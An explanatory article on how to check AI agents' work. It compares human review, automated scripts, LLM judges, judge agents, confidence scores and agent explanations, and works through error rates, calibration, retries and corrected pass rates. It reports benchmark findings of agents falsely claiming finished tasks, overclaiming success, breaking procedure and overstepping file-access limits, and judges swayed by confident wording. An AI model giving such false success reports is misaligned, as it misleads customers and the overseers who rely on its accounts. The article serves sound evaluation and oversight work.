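# Checking the work of AI agents with judge agents, confidence scores and the agents' own explanations

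## Five ways to check an agent's work

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. A program called a harness gives the model a task, then carries out the actions it requests (such as opening a file, running a command or looking up a customer) and returns the results until the model sends a final message. Companies use agents to write software, deal with customers, operate web browsers and compile research. After a run ends, someone has to decide whether the work is right.

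People check an agent's work in five main ways. They inspect it themselves, run a program that passes or fails it by fixed rules, ask a second language model for a verdict, ask the agent how sure it is, or read the agent's own account of what it did and why. The first two methods are far older than language models. The other three depend on a model's judgment or report, and people use them because they cost little and work on tasks for which nobody has written a test.

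An agent's run produces a trajectory and an end state. The trajectory is the full record of the run, including the messages, the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. The end state is the condition of the files, database or website afterwards, regardless of what the agent says about it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The message "Your flight has been booked" is part of the trajectory, and the end state is whether the reservation exists in the database.

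### How a finished-looking output can be wrong

The five checks all use the same invented example. A customer of an online shop asks the shop's agent to cancel an order and refund the $80 she paid by card. The agent later writes that it has cancelled the order and sent $80 back to her card. The message is polite, specific and complete, but the agent could have written it whether or not it had issued the refund.

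Agents sometimes claim to have completed a task when the end state shows they failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success and gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. An agent that admits it could not do the task, or passes the customer to a human, has failed honestly. That is much less of a problem because somebody then picks up the case. After a false success, the customer thinks the matter is closed, and nobody looks again until the refund doesn't arrive.

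Often the agent never made the change, or made only part of it. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark (a set of test tasks with a scoring method) built around calendars, notes, reminders and email, found missing, incomplete or misdirected writes to the real tools in 95.4% of the runs that did not pass. The agents had frequently produced plausible intermediate work first. In other runs the agent made the wrong change, as if the shop's refund were for $8 or went to store credit. *DevicesWorld* (2026), which tests agents that work across several devices, describes agents that confirmed only that a file existed or that a command had returned successfully, and never checked the file's contents. Some pressed save or send and declared the task finished without checking the result.

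Making another observation doesn't always help, though. *RUIBench* (2026) tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on controlling robots. Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed episodes by claiming it had completed the task, and Codex ended 70.9% of its failed episodes that way. The agents made most of these false claims without a fresh observation. But a second model, shown only the final images the agents had already received, recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's, so the agents usually already had evidence of the failure.

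An agent can also report honestly and still be wrong. *AgentFaultBench* (2026) runs agents against a real installation of GitLab, a code-hosting service, and tampers with the replies, so that the response an agent reads can differ from what the server did. In the shop, a payment system could similarly return "refund accepted" and then fail to send the money. The agent's account would match its trajectory, but the customer would still be owed $80.

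Finally, an agent can reach the right end state in an unacceptable way. For example, the $80 might arrive even though the agent broke the shop's rules by not asking the customer to confirm the cancellation. *AgentFaultBench* scores state completion and process completion separately. Advani cites work by Cao, Driouich and Thomas, who call such a run a corrupt success and found procedural violations in 27–78% of the runs that one customer-service benchmark had counted as successes. That range is too wide to support a single estimate, but even 27% is a lot.

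### The five checks applied to one refund

In a manual check, a shop employee opens the customer's account and sees that the order is cancelled and the refund is missing. She can also read the trajectory, and may notice a problem nobody thought to write a rule about, such as the agent pressing the customer to take store credit. Manual checks take a lot of time, however. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had three experts grade the work of three coding agents on 55 programming tasks with 365 requirements in total. The grading took 86.5 hours, including 28.5 hours spent resolving disagreements. The paper estimates the cost at $1,297.50, assuming $15 an hour, which is low for expert labour.

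The automated check is a script that queries the database to see whether the order has the status "cancelled" and whether there is exactly one refund of $80 to the original card. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated retail and airline customer service, works this way. After each conversation, a program compares the whole database with the one goal state that the task allows, then looks for required facts, such as the amount, in the agent's messages to the customer. Each check gives 0 or 1, and the score is their product, so a failure on either gives zero. The comparison is quick, but preparing the tasks takes a lot of work, because the method is fair only if each task has a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues rewrote the customer's instructions until they could find no ambiguity left, ran each retail task more than 40 times, and reviewed every task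 with a low success rate by hand.

Even for an ordinary cancellation, a script's author has to work out in advance which outcomes the shop's rules permit. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to τ-bench, a customer wants an air purifier taken off an order. If that is impossible, she wants the whole order cancelled with the refund on a gift card, and if the shop can't refund to a gift card, she wants nothing cancelled. A script also fails good work that its author did not foresee. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a booking task in τ²-bench by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off. A script that checks only the database will also pass the agent that skipped the confirmation, which is why Yao and colleagues concede that a matching database may be necessary but not sufficient.

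One way to check an agent's work is to have another language model judge it from text alone. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes this as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work under evaluation, C is the accompanying context, such as a grading guide or a reference answer, and ŷ is the verdict. Nothing outside x and C can affect the verdict. If a refund is missing and nothing in the text shows it, the judge cannot find out. The survey calls such judges passive observers, which assess how correct a response looks.

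A judge agent can gather its own evidence about the work by opening files, running code or inspecting the end state. In the survey's notation, it starts from a state s₀ that contains the work, chooses an action aₜ, receives an observation oₜ, updates its state to sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ), and gives a verdict from the final state. For the refund, the first action might be a query to the refunds table. The query returns nothing, so the verdict is a fail. The survey's definition also includes panels of models that criticise one another's reasoning without using any outside evidence. Such a panel could not check the database, so the term "judge agent" is more useful when limited to judges that can gather their own evidence.

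Letting a judge look things up need not cost much more money. Zhuge and colleagues' judge agent finished the grading in 118 minutes for $30.58, and their text-only judge finished in 11 minutes for $29.63. The costs were nearly equal because the judge agent picked out the relevant files, while the text-only judge had to process far more text per question. These are 2024 prices, and the ratio between them matters more than the amounts.

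In the fourth check, the agent states how confident it is, for example that it is 95% sure the refund went through. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) defines this confidence as the probability that an agent built on a given model succeeds at a task, given the information available when somebody asks. Adding the figure to the agent's closing message costs almost nothing but provides no new evidence. The shop still has to choose a threshold, for instance by sending every refund below 90% to a member of staff. Kaddour and colleagues instead asked a second copy of the same model, which could read the code before answering. Each estimate cost $0.23, or $0.52 when the researchers instructed it to look for bugs. Used this way, the second copy partly resembles a judge agent that gives its verdict as a number.

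The last check is to read the agent's justification, meaning anything it says in support of its work. It might write that it found the order, saw that it had not shipped, cancelled it and refunded the full amount to the card.

| Check | Evidence it sees | Who produced the evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual check | The account itself; the trajectory if the person reads it | The shop's systems; partly the agent | Staff time: 86.5 hours in Zhuge and colleagues' comparison |
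| Automated check | The database fields named in the script | The shop's systems | Careful work to write, almost nothing to run |
| Text-only judge | The message or trajectory it receives | The agent, plus any tool results in the record | 11 minutes and $29.63 in the same comparison |
| Judge agent | The same text, plus whatever it looks up | The agent and the shop's systems | 118 minutes and $30.58 in the same comparison |
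| Confidence score | Whatever the model has in view when it answers | Mostly the agent | One extra line, or $0.23–0.52 for a separate estimate |
| Justification | The agent's account | The agent | A reader's time |

The third column is the most important. Rows in a refunds table come from the payment system, and the agent cannot create one by describing it. The closing message, the 95% confidence score and the explanation all come from the agent being checked, so a text-only judge that sees only the message is grading the agent's description of its work. The full trajectory gives the judge better evidence because it includes results written by the tools, but the agent chose which tools to call. If it never queried the refund, the judge has no result to read. Advani also found that text-reading judges rated trajectories with confident closing language as more complete, whether or not the task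 had succeeded.

A check that uses independent evidence can still be wrong, for example if a script queries the wrong table or an employee opens the wrong account. But those errors don't depend on how persuasively the agent writes.

### Three kinds of justification

An agent may combine three kinds of statement in one paragraph. It may explain why it acted, as in "I refunded the card because that is how the customer paid." It may give a work report, which is a statement of what it did and achieved, as in "I cancelled the order and issued a refund of $80." It may also argue that the result is right, as in "The refund is correct because the order had not shipped and $80 was the full price." It is easy to treat evidence for one of these statements as evidence for the others.

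Someone can check a work report line by line against the trajectory and the end state to see whether each action took place. *CodeActionBench* (2026), which tests agents that write code to control robots, requires every agent to finish with a report and a separate yes-or-no claim of success. A program then compares the claim with the result. A claim of success on a failed attempt is an overclaim, and a claim of failure on a successful attempt is an underclaim. The three agents for which the benchmark gives figures overclaimed on 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts. Another outcome is possible, since 69 attempts hit a budget limit before the agent had reported anything. It would be a mistake to score those attempts as either honest or wrong.

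If the result is wrong, so is the argument that it is right. A reviewer can test this argument without knowing how the agent reached its answer, but may find it persuasive even when it is false. In an example from Kaddour and colleagues, the reviewing copy of the model called a software patch "a correct and complete fix", gave it a 92% chance of success, and was wrong. Advani found the same problem in the reasoning of one model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its false successes, the model explained at length why the requested action should have worked but did not try to find out whether it had.

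The agent's reason for acting can't be looked up in a database. The record shows that the refund went to the card, but not what inside the model produced that choice. The model may have composed the sentence about how the customer paid after making the choice. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what drove the answer, and researchers have to establish that by experiment, for example by changing the supposed reason and seeing whether the behaviour changes. A work report is also called faithful if the records support it, so an agent can give a faithful report of its actions and an unfaithful explanation of them in the same message.

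### Measuring how well a check works

Suppose the shop's agent handles 100 refunds and only 20 leave the account as it should be. A check of some kind passes or fails each one:

| | Refund correct | Refund failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check accepts | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Check rejects | 5 | 72 | 77 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The false acceptance rate, which most papers call the false positive rate, is the share of failed outputs that the check passes, here 8 of 80, or 10%. The false rejection rate, or false negative rate, is the share of correct outputs that the check fails, here 5 of 20, or 25%. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, here 15 of 23, or 65%. The check catches nine failures in ten, but about one in three of the refunds it accepts is still wrong because 80 of the 100 outputs were failures.

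The meaning of any published figure depends on its denominator. The 82.1% from *RUIBench* is a share of failed episodes, so it is the false acceptance rate of the agent's own "done" when that is treated as a check. The share of "done" claims that are false is one minus the precision, which can be very different.

A judge's false acceptance rate can depend on which agent it is grading. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) kept the judges fixed and changed the agents they graded. On tasks that both agents in a pair had failed, the judges' false acceptance rates differed significantly in 26.7% of the comparisons. When the researchers estimated a judge's errors on one agent and used them to correct its verdicts on another, the average error in the measured gap between agents rose from 4.3 to 6.7 percentage points. The paper describes the practical consequences on its own data as mild, which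 seems fair given that the uncorrected error was 4.3 points. Still, these differences are a reason to measure a judge's errors on the agent one plans to use.

Many studies report a simpler measure, the percentage of cases in which the check and a trusted grader agree. In the refund table, that is 15 + 72 = 87 out of 100. High agreement can be misleading, because a check that rejected every refund without looking would still be right in 80 of the 100 cases, even though it would never let a correct refund through. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) makes the general point that when one outcome dominates, a grader can score well by always predicting it.

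Zhuge and colleagues tested a text-only judge, which did not see the collected trajectories, on three coding agents. It agreed with the human consensus on 84.15% of requirements for MetaGPT, the weakest agent, but on only 65.30% and 60.38% for the two stronger ones. Agreement fell because the stronger agents met more requirements while the judge's pass rate stayed low. The judge passed between 11% and 19% of requirements for each agent, whereas by the human count MetaGPT had met 22% and the other two had met 45% and 43%.

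Cohen's kappa is the usual correction. It asks how far the agreement exceeds what chance would give:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if both graders kept their overall pass rates but assigned passes at random. In the refund table, the check passes 23% of cases and 20% should pass, so by chance they would agree on "pass" in 0.23 × 0.20 = 0.046 of cases and on "fail" in 0.77 × 0.80 = 0.616. Pₑ is then 0.662, and κ = (0.87 − 0.662) / (1 − 0.662), or about 0.62. The check that rejects everything has Pₒ = Pₑ = 0.80, so its kappa is 0.

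Correcting for chance agreement can lower a judge's score considerably. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 language-model judges with human preferences on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. The judge with the highest kappa agreed with people 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was 0.511. Those two figures imply a chance agreement (Pₑ) of about 69%. The paper attributes the gap between agreement and kappa to balanced labels, but this seems inconsistent with the formula, because two equally common labels would give a Pₑ of only 50%.

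Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one label is very rare. If two graders each flag 2 of 100 runs as rule violations, but never the same ones, they agree on 96 runs. Chance agreement is 0.9608, so kappa is −0.02, about what guessing would give. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their limits, one judge model reached a kappa of 0.85 against human graders on improper file reading. On two kinds of violation that hardly ever occurred, its kappas were −0.01 and −0.02 despite high raw agreement. Statisticians have long known about this effect, which *High Agreement and High Prevalence* traces to very common outcomes and to graders who strongly favor one answer. *Balanced Accuracy* argues that agreement is the wrong thing to measure when the true answer is available. That seems right for the refund, where the shop can check the database and learn more from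 the two error rates than from any kappa. When the only reference is another person's opinion, kappa is still better than raw percentage agreement.

Confidence scores are numbers, not verdicts, so they need different measures. Discrimination, which papers report as AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose the agent claimed 95% confidence on 60 of the 100 refunds and got 15 of them right, then claimed 70% on the other 40 and got 5 right. Its 20 successes and 80 failures form 1,600 pairs. The success has the higher score in 525 pairs and the scores tie in 850, so the AUROC is (525 + 850/2) / 1,600, or about 0.59.

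Calibration is how closely confidence scores match the share of cases that are correct. Of the refunds marked 95%, 25% were correct, a gap of 70 percentage points. Of those marked 70%, 12.5% were correct, a gap of 57.5 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the share of cases in each group: 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.575 = 0.65, where 0 would be perfect. Kaddour and colleagues found a similar gap in a real agent, which predicted a 77% success rate on average and succeeded 22% of the time.

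Calibration error can fall to zero without any improvement in AUROC. If the shop replaced every "95%" with 25% and every "70%" with 12.5%, the calibration error on these 100 refunds would be zero, but the AUROC would stay at 0.59 because the order of the scores would not have changed. Kaddour and colleagues did roughly this to one model's estimates with a standard statistical rescaling. The calibration error dropped from 0.42 to 0.01, but the rescaling preserved the order of the estimates, so it could not raise the AUROC above its original 0.58. A shop with such scores could estimate quite accurately how many of its refunds had failed, but the scores would be little help in finding them.

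## What probability theory says about imperfect checks

How much to trust a judge's "accept" depends on the agent's accuracy as well as the judge's. For example, a judge might accept 90% of correct outputs and 20% of failed ones. If an agent gets 300 of 1,000 tasks right, this judge accepts 270 of the correct outputs and 140 of the 700 failed ones, so 66% of the 410 accepted outputs are correct. If a weaker agent gets only 50 right, the same judge accepts 45 correct outputs and 190 failed ones, so only 19% of the 235 accepted outputs are correct.

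Write b for the share of outputs that are correct, t for the share of correct outputs the judge accepts, and f for its false acceptance rate. Then

precision = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

The same formula is easier to use with odds. An acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by t/f, which for this judge is 0.90/0.20 = 4.5. Odds of 3 to 7 become 13.5 to 7, a probability of 66%, and odds of 1 to 19 become 4.5 to 19, a probability of 19%.

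When most outputs are failures, lowering the false acceptance rate f improves precision much more than raising t, the share of correct outputs the judge accepts. With 300 correct outputs, a judge that never rejected a correct one would raise precision only from 66% to 68%. Halving f to 10% would raise it to 79%, and reaching 95% would require an f of about 2%. The judge's rejections are already quite reliable, since 560 of the 590 were failures.

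### Retrying until the judge accepts

An obvious response to a rejection is to run the agent again. Suppose every attempt at every task has the same 30% chance of being correct, independently of earlier attempts. An attempt is then correct and accepted with probability 0.27, wrong and accepted with probability 0.14, and rejected with probability 0.59. Each retry after a rejection has the same three probabilities, so whichever attempt the judge finally accepts has a 0.27/0.41, or 66%, chance of being correct.

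Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general result. With a = bt for "correct and accepted" and s for "accepted", the probability of ending up with a correct output after at most N attempts is

S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor climbs towards 1 as N grows. The first is the precision, and no number of retries changes it.

But retrying lowers precision when tasks differ in difficulty, as they usually do. The table compares 1,000 equally hard tasks with an extreme case in which the agent always succeeds on 300 tasks and always fails on the other 700. In both cases, the agent's success rate on the first attempt is 30%.

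| Attempts allowed | Equal tasks: correct / wrong accepted | Precision | Split tasks: correct / wrong accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 / 140 | 66% | 270 / 140 | 66% |
| 2 | 429 / 223 | 66% | 297 / 252 | 54% |
| 5 | 611 / 317 | 66% | 300 / 471 | 39% |
| 10 | 655 / 340 | 66% | 300 / 625 | 32% |

In the split case, a rejection is a sign that the agent can't do the task, and each retry gives the judge another 20% chance of accepting a failure. Real tasks fall somewhere between the two columns. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves an average problem from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time. If all problems were equally hard, the model would solve 96% of them at least once in ten tries. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

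Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this with two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They accepted programs that passed each benchmark's original unit tests, then used a much larger set of hidden tests to determine which programs were correct. A larger share of the weaker models' accepted programs were wrong. If a weak model's accepted programs are correct less often than a strong model's first attempts, the weak model can't catch up by retrying, no matter how many attempts it gets. This was true of several of the models they tested when compared with GPT-4o.

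The paper also penalized mistakes, giving 1 point for a correct program and deducting between 0 and 8 points for a wrong program that passed the tests. It deducted nothing for computing. When the penalty was 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models plotted. When the penalty was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero. How quickly retrying stopped being worthwhile varied a lot between models, for reasons the paper could not identify. The paper gives no evidence about which penalty is right for any real use.

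For Llama 3.1 8B, the paper's theoretical model treats 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so 84% of the programs accepted on a first attempt are correct. After one rejection, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%, so only 58% of the programs accepted on the second attempt are correct. On the third attempt the share falls to 42%, so anyone who loses as much from a wrong program as they gain from a correct one should stop after two attempts.

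Across 17 models on HumanEval, Iyengar found that the false acceptance rate of the original tests rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. He calls this a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but he measures the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, while they measure the share of accepted programs that are wrong. His result can therefore be consistent with the finding about weaker models. Suppose the weaker model solves 10% of tasks and the stronger one 90%, and the tests pass all correct programs. With Iyengar's two rates, about 12% of the weaker model's accepted programs are wrong, against about 3% of the stronger model's, because the stronger model writes far fewer wrong programs.

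Retrying repairs false rejections by allowing another attempt when the judge turns down a good output. Without a second attempt, the good output is lost. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, Iyengar found that filtering a coding agent's single attempt through a language-model judge lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. A retry experiment should count wrong acceptances separately from solved tasks, as *Give Up to Get More* (2026) does by reporting the share of inputs for which the process returned a wrong answer.

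### Correcting a reported pass rate

A company may be able to estimate how many accepted outputs are wrong even if it cannot tell which ones. The judge above passed 410 of 1,000 outputs, a raw pass rate of 41%, while the agent's true success rate was 30%. For the weaker agent, the raw pass rate is 23.5% and the true success rate is 5%. The stronger agent therefore succeeds six times as often as the weaker one, but its raw pass rate is less than twice as high.

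If θ is the true success rate, the expected pass rate is p = θt + (1 − θ)f. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (t − f)

Here that is (0.41 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.30. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical testing in 1978. In practice t and f are unknown, so evaluators have to estimate them from a sample that both people and the judge have graded.

When an agent is right two-thirds of the time, this judge's false acceptances and false rejections cancel out. The judge overstates the success rate of agents that are right less often than that and understates it for agents that are right more often. Someone comparing a weak agent with a strong one would therefore see a smaller difference than there is.

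The correction fails in several situations. If the judge accepts failures nearly as often as successes, t − f is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies any error in the inputs. With t = 0.60 and f = 0.50, an error of one percentage point in the pass rate becomes an error of ten points in the estimated success rate. A small labelled sample can also produce an impossible estimate. If the sample gave a false acceptance rate of 25% when the true rate was 20%, the weaker agent's estimated success rate would be about −2%. And if the judge's error rates on the labelled sample differ from those on the new outputs, the estimate is wrong however large the sample is. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found such differences when the same judge checked different agents.

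An honest report therefore needs an interval as well as a corrected figure. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive one that includes the uncertainty in both samples. Apart from small-sample adjustments, the variance is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² t(1 − t)/m₁] / (t − f)²

where n is the number of outputs the judge graded, m₀ the number of labelled failures and m₁ the number of labelled successes. With 1,000 judged outputs and 100 labels of each kind, the running example gives 30% plus or minus about 9 percentage points. Having the judge grade 10,000 outputs would only narrow that to about 8 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

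Lee and colleagues tested the method in 10,000 simulated runs per setting, with a judge that accepted 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Their 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained it, except at a few values where the two kinds of error cancelled. On real human votes comparing chatbots, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, which is too wide to distinguish two similar models.

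A popular alternative, prediction-powered inference, measures the average gap between the judge and the human graders on the labelled sample and subtracts it from the judge's score. It can give narrower intervals, but it assumes that the gap is the same for the outputs under evaluation. In the running example, the gap for the stronger agent is 11 points. Subtracting 11 points from the weaker agent's 23.5% gives 12.5%, but the true success rate is 5%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives 5% because it assumes only that the judge's two error rates stay the same, even if the success rate changes. Drawing the labelled sample at random from the outputs under evaluation avoids the problem.

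Other recent work calls for much the same information. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's two acceptance rates into the estimate itself, and says that most evaluations either treat verdicts as the truth or apply rough fixes such as averaging over several prompts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) includes a checklist that asks authors to state whether they corrected the scores, how many labels they used, whether one labelled sample served several models, and which sources of random variation the interval includes. It also warns that when two models are nearly tied, a modest leftover bias can put the wrong one ahead.

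### How many human labels a judge can save

People could instead produce the 200 labels in the running example by grading randomly chosen outputs and ignoring the judge. Their estimate would be 30% plus or minus 6.4 points, a smaller margin of error than the 9 points from the correction. Lee and colleagues found the same thing with their chatbot votes, where human grading alone would have beaten the corrected scores of all seven judges they tried. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, a corrected judge did better than human grading alone.

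Combining the human grades with the judge's verdicts is better still, and *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) works out how much that can help. The paper assumes that each output is either right or wrong, that people label a random sample, and that judge verdicts are unlimited. The estimate must be unbiased and use only the labels and verdicts, without modelling how these depend on the particular task. If the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right, adding the verdicts helps at most as much as doubling the number of human labels, so 100 labels plus a million verdicts give an estimate no more precise than 200 labels would.

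The argument first uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, to show that verdicts can multiply the effective number of labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between verdict and truth. It then shows that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges.

An example shows where the half comes from. Suppose an agent is right on 90 of 100 tasks and the judge is wrong about 10 of them. The judge is most informative if all 10 errors are rejections of correct work. It then accepts 80 outputs, all correct, and rejects 20, of which half are correct. Without the verdicts, the variance per output is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With them, only the rejected outputs are uncertain, and the average variance is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. Each label is then worth 0.09/0.05 = 1.8 labels without the verdicts. If the agent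 and the judge are each right 99% of the time, the same calculation gives 1.98. If the judge in the first example instead made all 10 errors by accepting failures, it would accept everything and save no labels.

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on the MT-Bench chat questions. The gain stayed below a factor of two, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Replacing yes-or-no verdicts with the judge's probabilities increased the gain a little, to slightly above two for one moderately weaker model, but not above two for models near the judge's level.

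The theorem's condition does not hold in the running example, where the judge agrees with the truth on 83% of outputs and is far more accurate than an agent that succeeds 30% of the time. The limit of two therefore does not apply, but the gain is still only 1.74, which would bring the 6.4-point margin down to 4.8. The gain can be much larger where checking is much easier than doing. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with a tenth of the model's errors could multiply the effective number of labels by up to 20. Checking may well be much easier than doing when it means looking up a refund in a database, but probably not when it means judging whether a research report has drawn the right conclusion.

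### What a second judge adds

Another way to use judges' verdicts is to accept only work that two or more judges all pass. If two judges each pass 20% of failures and their errors are independent, both will pass a given failure 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of the time. If they make identical errors, both will pass it 20% of the time, the same rate as one judge alone.

For anything in between, let r be the correlation between the two judges' verdicts on failed outputs. Both accept a failure with probability f² + r·f(1 − f), which is 12% when r is 0.5. With 300 correct outputs in 1,000 and the same correlation on correct and failed work, requiring both judges to accept gives the following:

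| Correlation between verdicts | Correct outputs accepted | Failures accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 243 | 28 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 257 | 84 | 75% |
| 1 (identical) | 270 | 140 | 66% |

A correlation of one half wipes out more than half of the improvement in precision.

Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found substantial agreement between pairs even on questions that both got wrong. In one case, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both had missed. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. This is a problem for panels because people tend to choose accurate models as judges. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) raises the same concern.

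A newer study, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), tested 15 models and found that when several missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Those two studies measured models answering questions. Iyengar studied models acting as judges, using eight models' published verdicts on answers to mathematics problems. On average, the judges accepted about half of the wrong answers. If they had erred independently at that rate, about 15% of the wrong answers would have been accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The actual share was a third.

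Adding votes can therefore lower precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. Majority voting amplifies whichever verdict is already more common among the judges. Iyengar proves that it lowers precision on a given task exactly when it raises the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones, assuming enough attempts that the judges eventually accept one. On the mathematics problems, going from one randomly chosen judge to a majority of nine such calls multiplied wrong acceptances by 1.05 and right ones by 1.03. Final accuracy barely changed, despite nine times as many judge calls. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the extra votes cut wrong acceptances by a quarter and raised right ones by 7%, and final accuracy with 64 attempts per question rose by 4.8 points.

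Measuring a panel's value therefore requires counting how often its judges accept the same failures on the task at hand. None of these figures comes from judges of agent runs. But if two judges read the same closing message about a refund, a false claim in it can mislead both, and letting one of them query the refunds table would probably help more than adding a third judge that reads only the message.

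### When skipping human review pays

Someone still has to decide which outputs to release without a human check. Suppose a review costs $20 and catches every error, and an error that gets through costs $200. If the probability that an output is correct is c, skipping the review has an expected cost of (1 − c) × $200. That is less than $20 when c is above 90%. In general the threshold is

c = 1 − (cost of review / cost of an error)

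If an error cost $2,000, the confidence threshold for skipping a $20 review would be 99%. A less effective review lowers the threshold because it prevents less loss. If an error costs $200 and the reviewer catches only half of the errors, the review prevents an expected loss of (1 − c) × $100, where c is the probability that the work is correct. Skipping the review then saves money when c is above 80%.

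If an agent is right 30% of the time, only 66% of the outputs accepted by the judge from the start of this section are correct. This is below the 90% threshold, so every accepted output would still need a review. An acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by 4.5, and 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The judge can therefore replace the reviewer only if the odds are at least 2 to 1 before the check, which means the agent already succeeds at least two-thirds of the time. For the agent that is right 30% of the time, requiring two such judges with independent errors to accept would raise precision to 89.7%, just short of the threshold.

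A confidence score could do the same job, but only if the stated probability is right. If an agent claims 92% confidence and that probability is right, the expected cost of skipping the review is 0.08 × $200 = $16, so the company saves $4 by skipping it. But if only half the outputs marked 92% are correct, the expected cost is $100, and the company loses an average of $80 on each output it doesn't review. Overconfidence of that size is plausible, since Kaddour and colleagues measured an even larger gap between confidence and accuracy. Before skipping reviews above a confidence threshold, the company should have people grade a random sample of the outputs just above it.

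## Audits of human review and automated tests

To measure a judge's error rates, researchers need outputs already labeled right or wrong. These labels usually come from automated tests or human graders, and both are sometimes wrong. Most of the evidence on how often they are wrong comes from software, where several groups have rechecked tests and reviews that other researchers had treated as correct.

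### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, an agent receives a description of a bug or missing feature and the project's code from before the developers dealt with it. The agent writes a patch, a set of edits to the code. A program then runs two groups of tests that the agent never sees: tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and tests that already pass and should still pass afterwards. The patch counts as correct only if it passes every test.

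The projects' developers wrote these tests to check their own solution, so a different solution can fail even if it works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function the developers had added, called `get_annotation`. The problem description never mentions that name, so a working patch that gives the function a different name fails. In an example from SymPy, a mathematics library, the tests cover three problems that the developers had fixed at once, but the agent's instructions describe only one.

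OpenAI audited 138 of the problems. At least six engineers examined each one, and another team checked any flaw they reported. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description. The tests required unstated details, such as a function name, in 35.5% of the problems and checked for features missing from the description in 18.8%. Another 5.1% had assorted faults.

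The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which it picked because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Unfair tests are one reason a model keeps failing, so the rate can't be generalized to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of all 500, and the true share is higher if any of the 362 unaudited problems are flawed too. The audit was also a poor way to find tests that are too lenient, because o3 would probably have passed those every time.

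Passing an unfair test can be a sign that a model has already seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django, so it had probably seen the answer in training.

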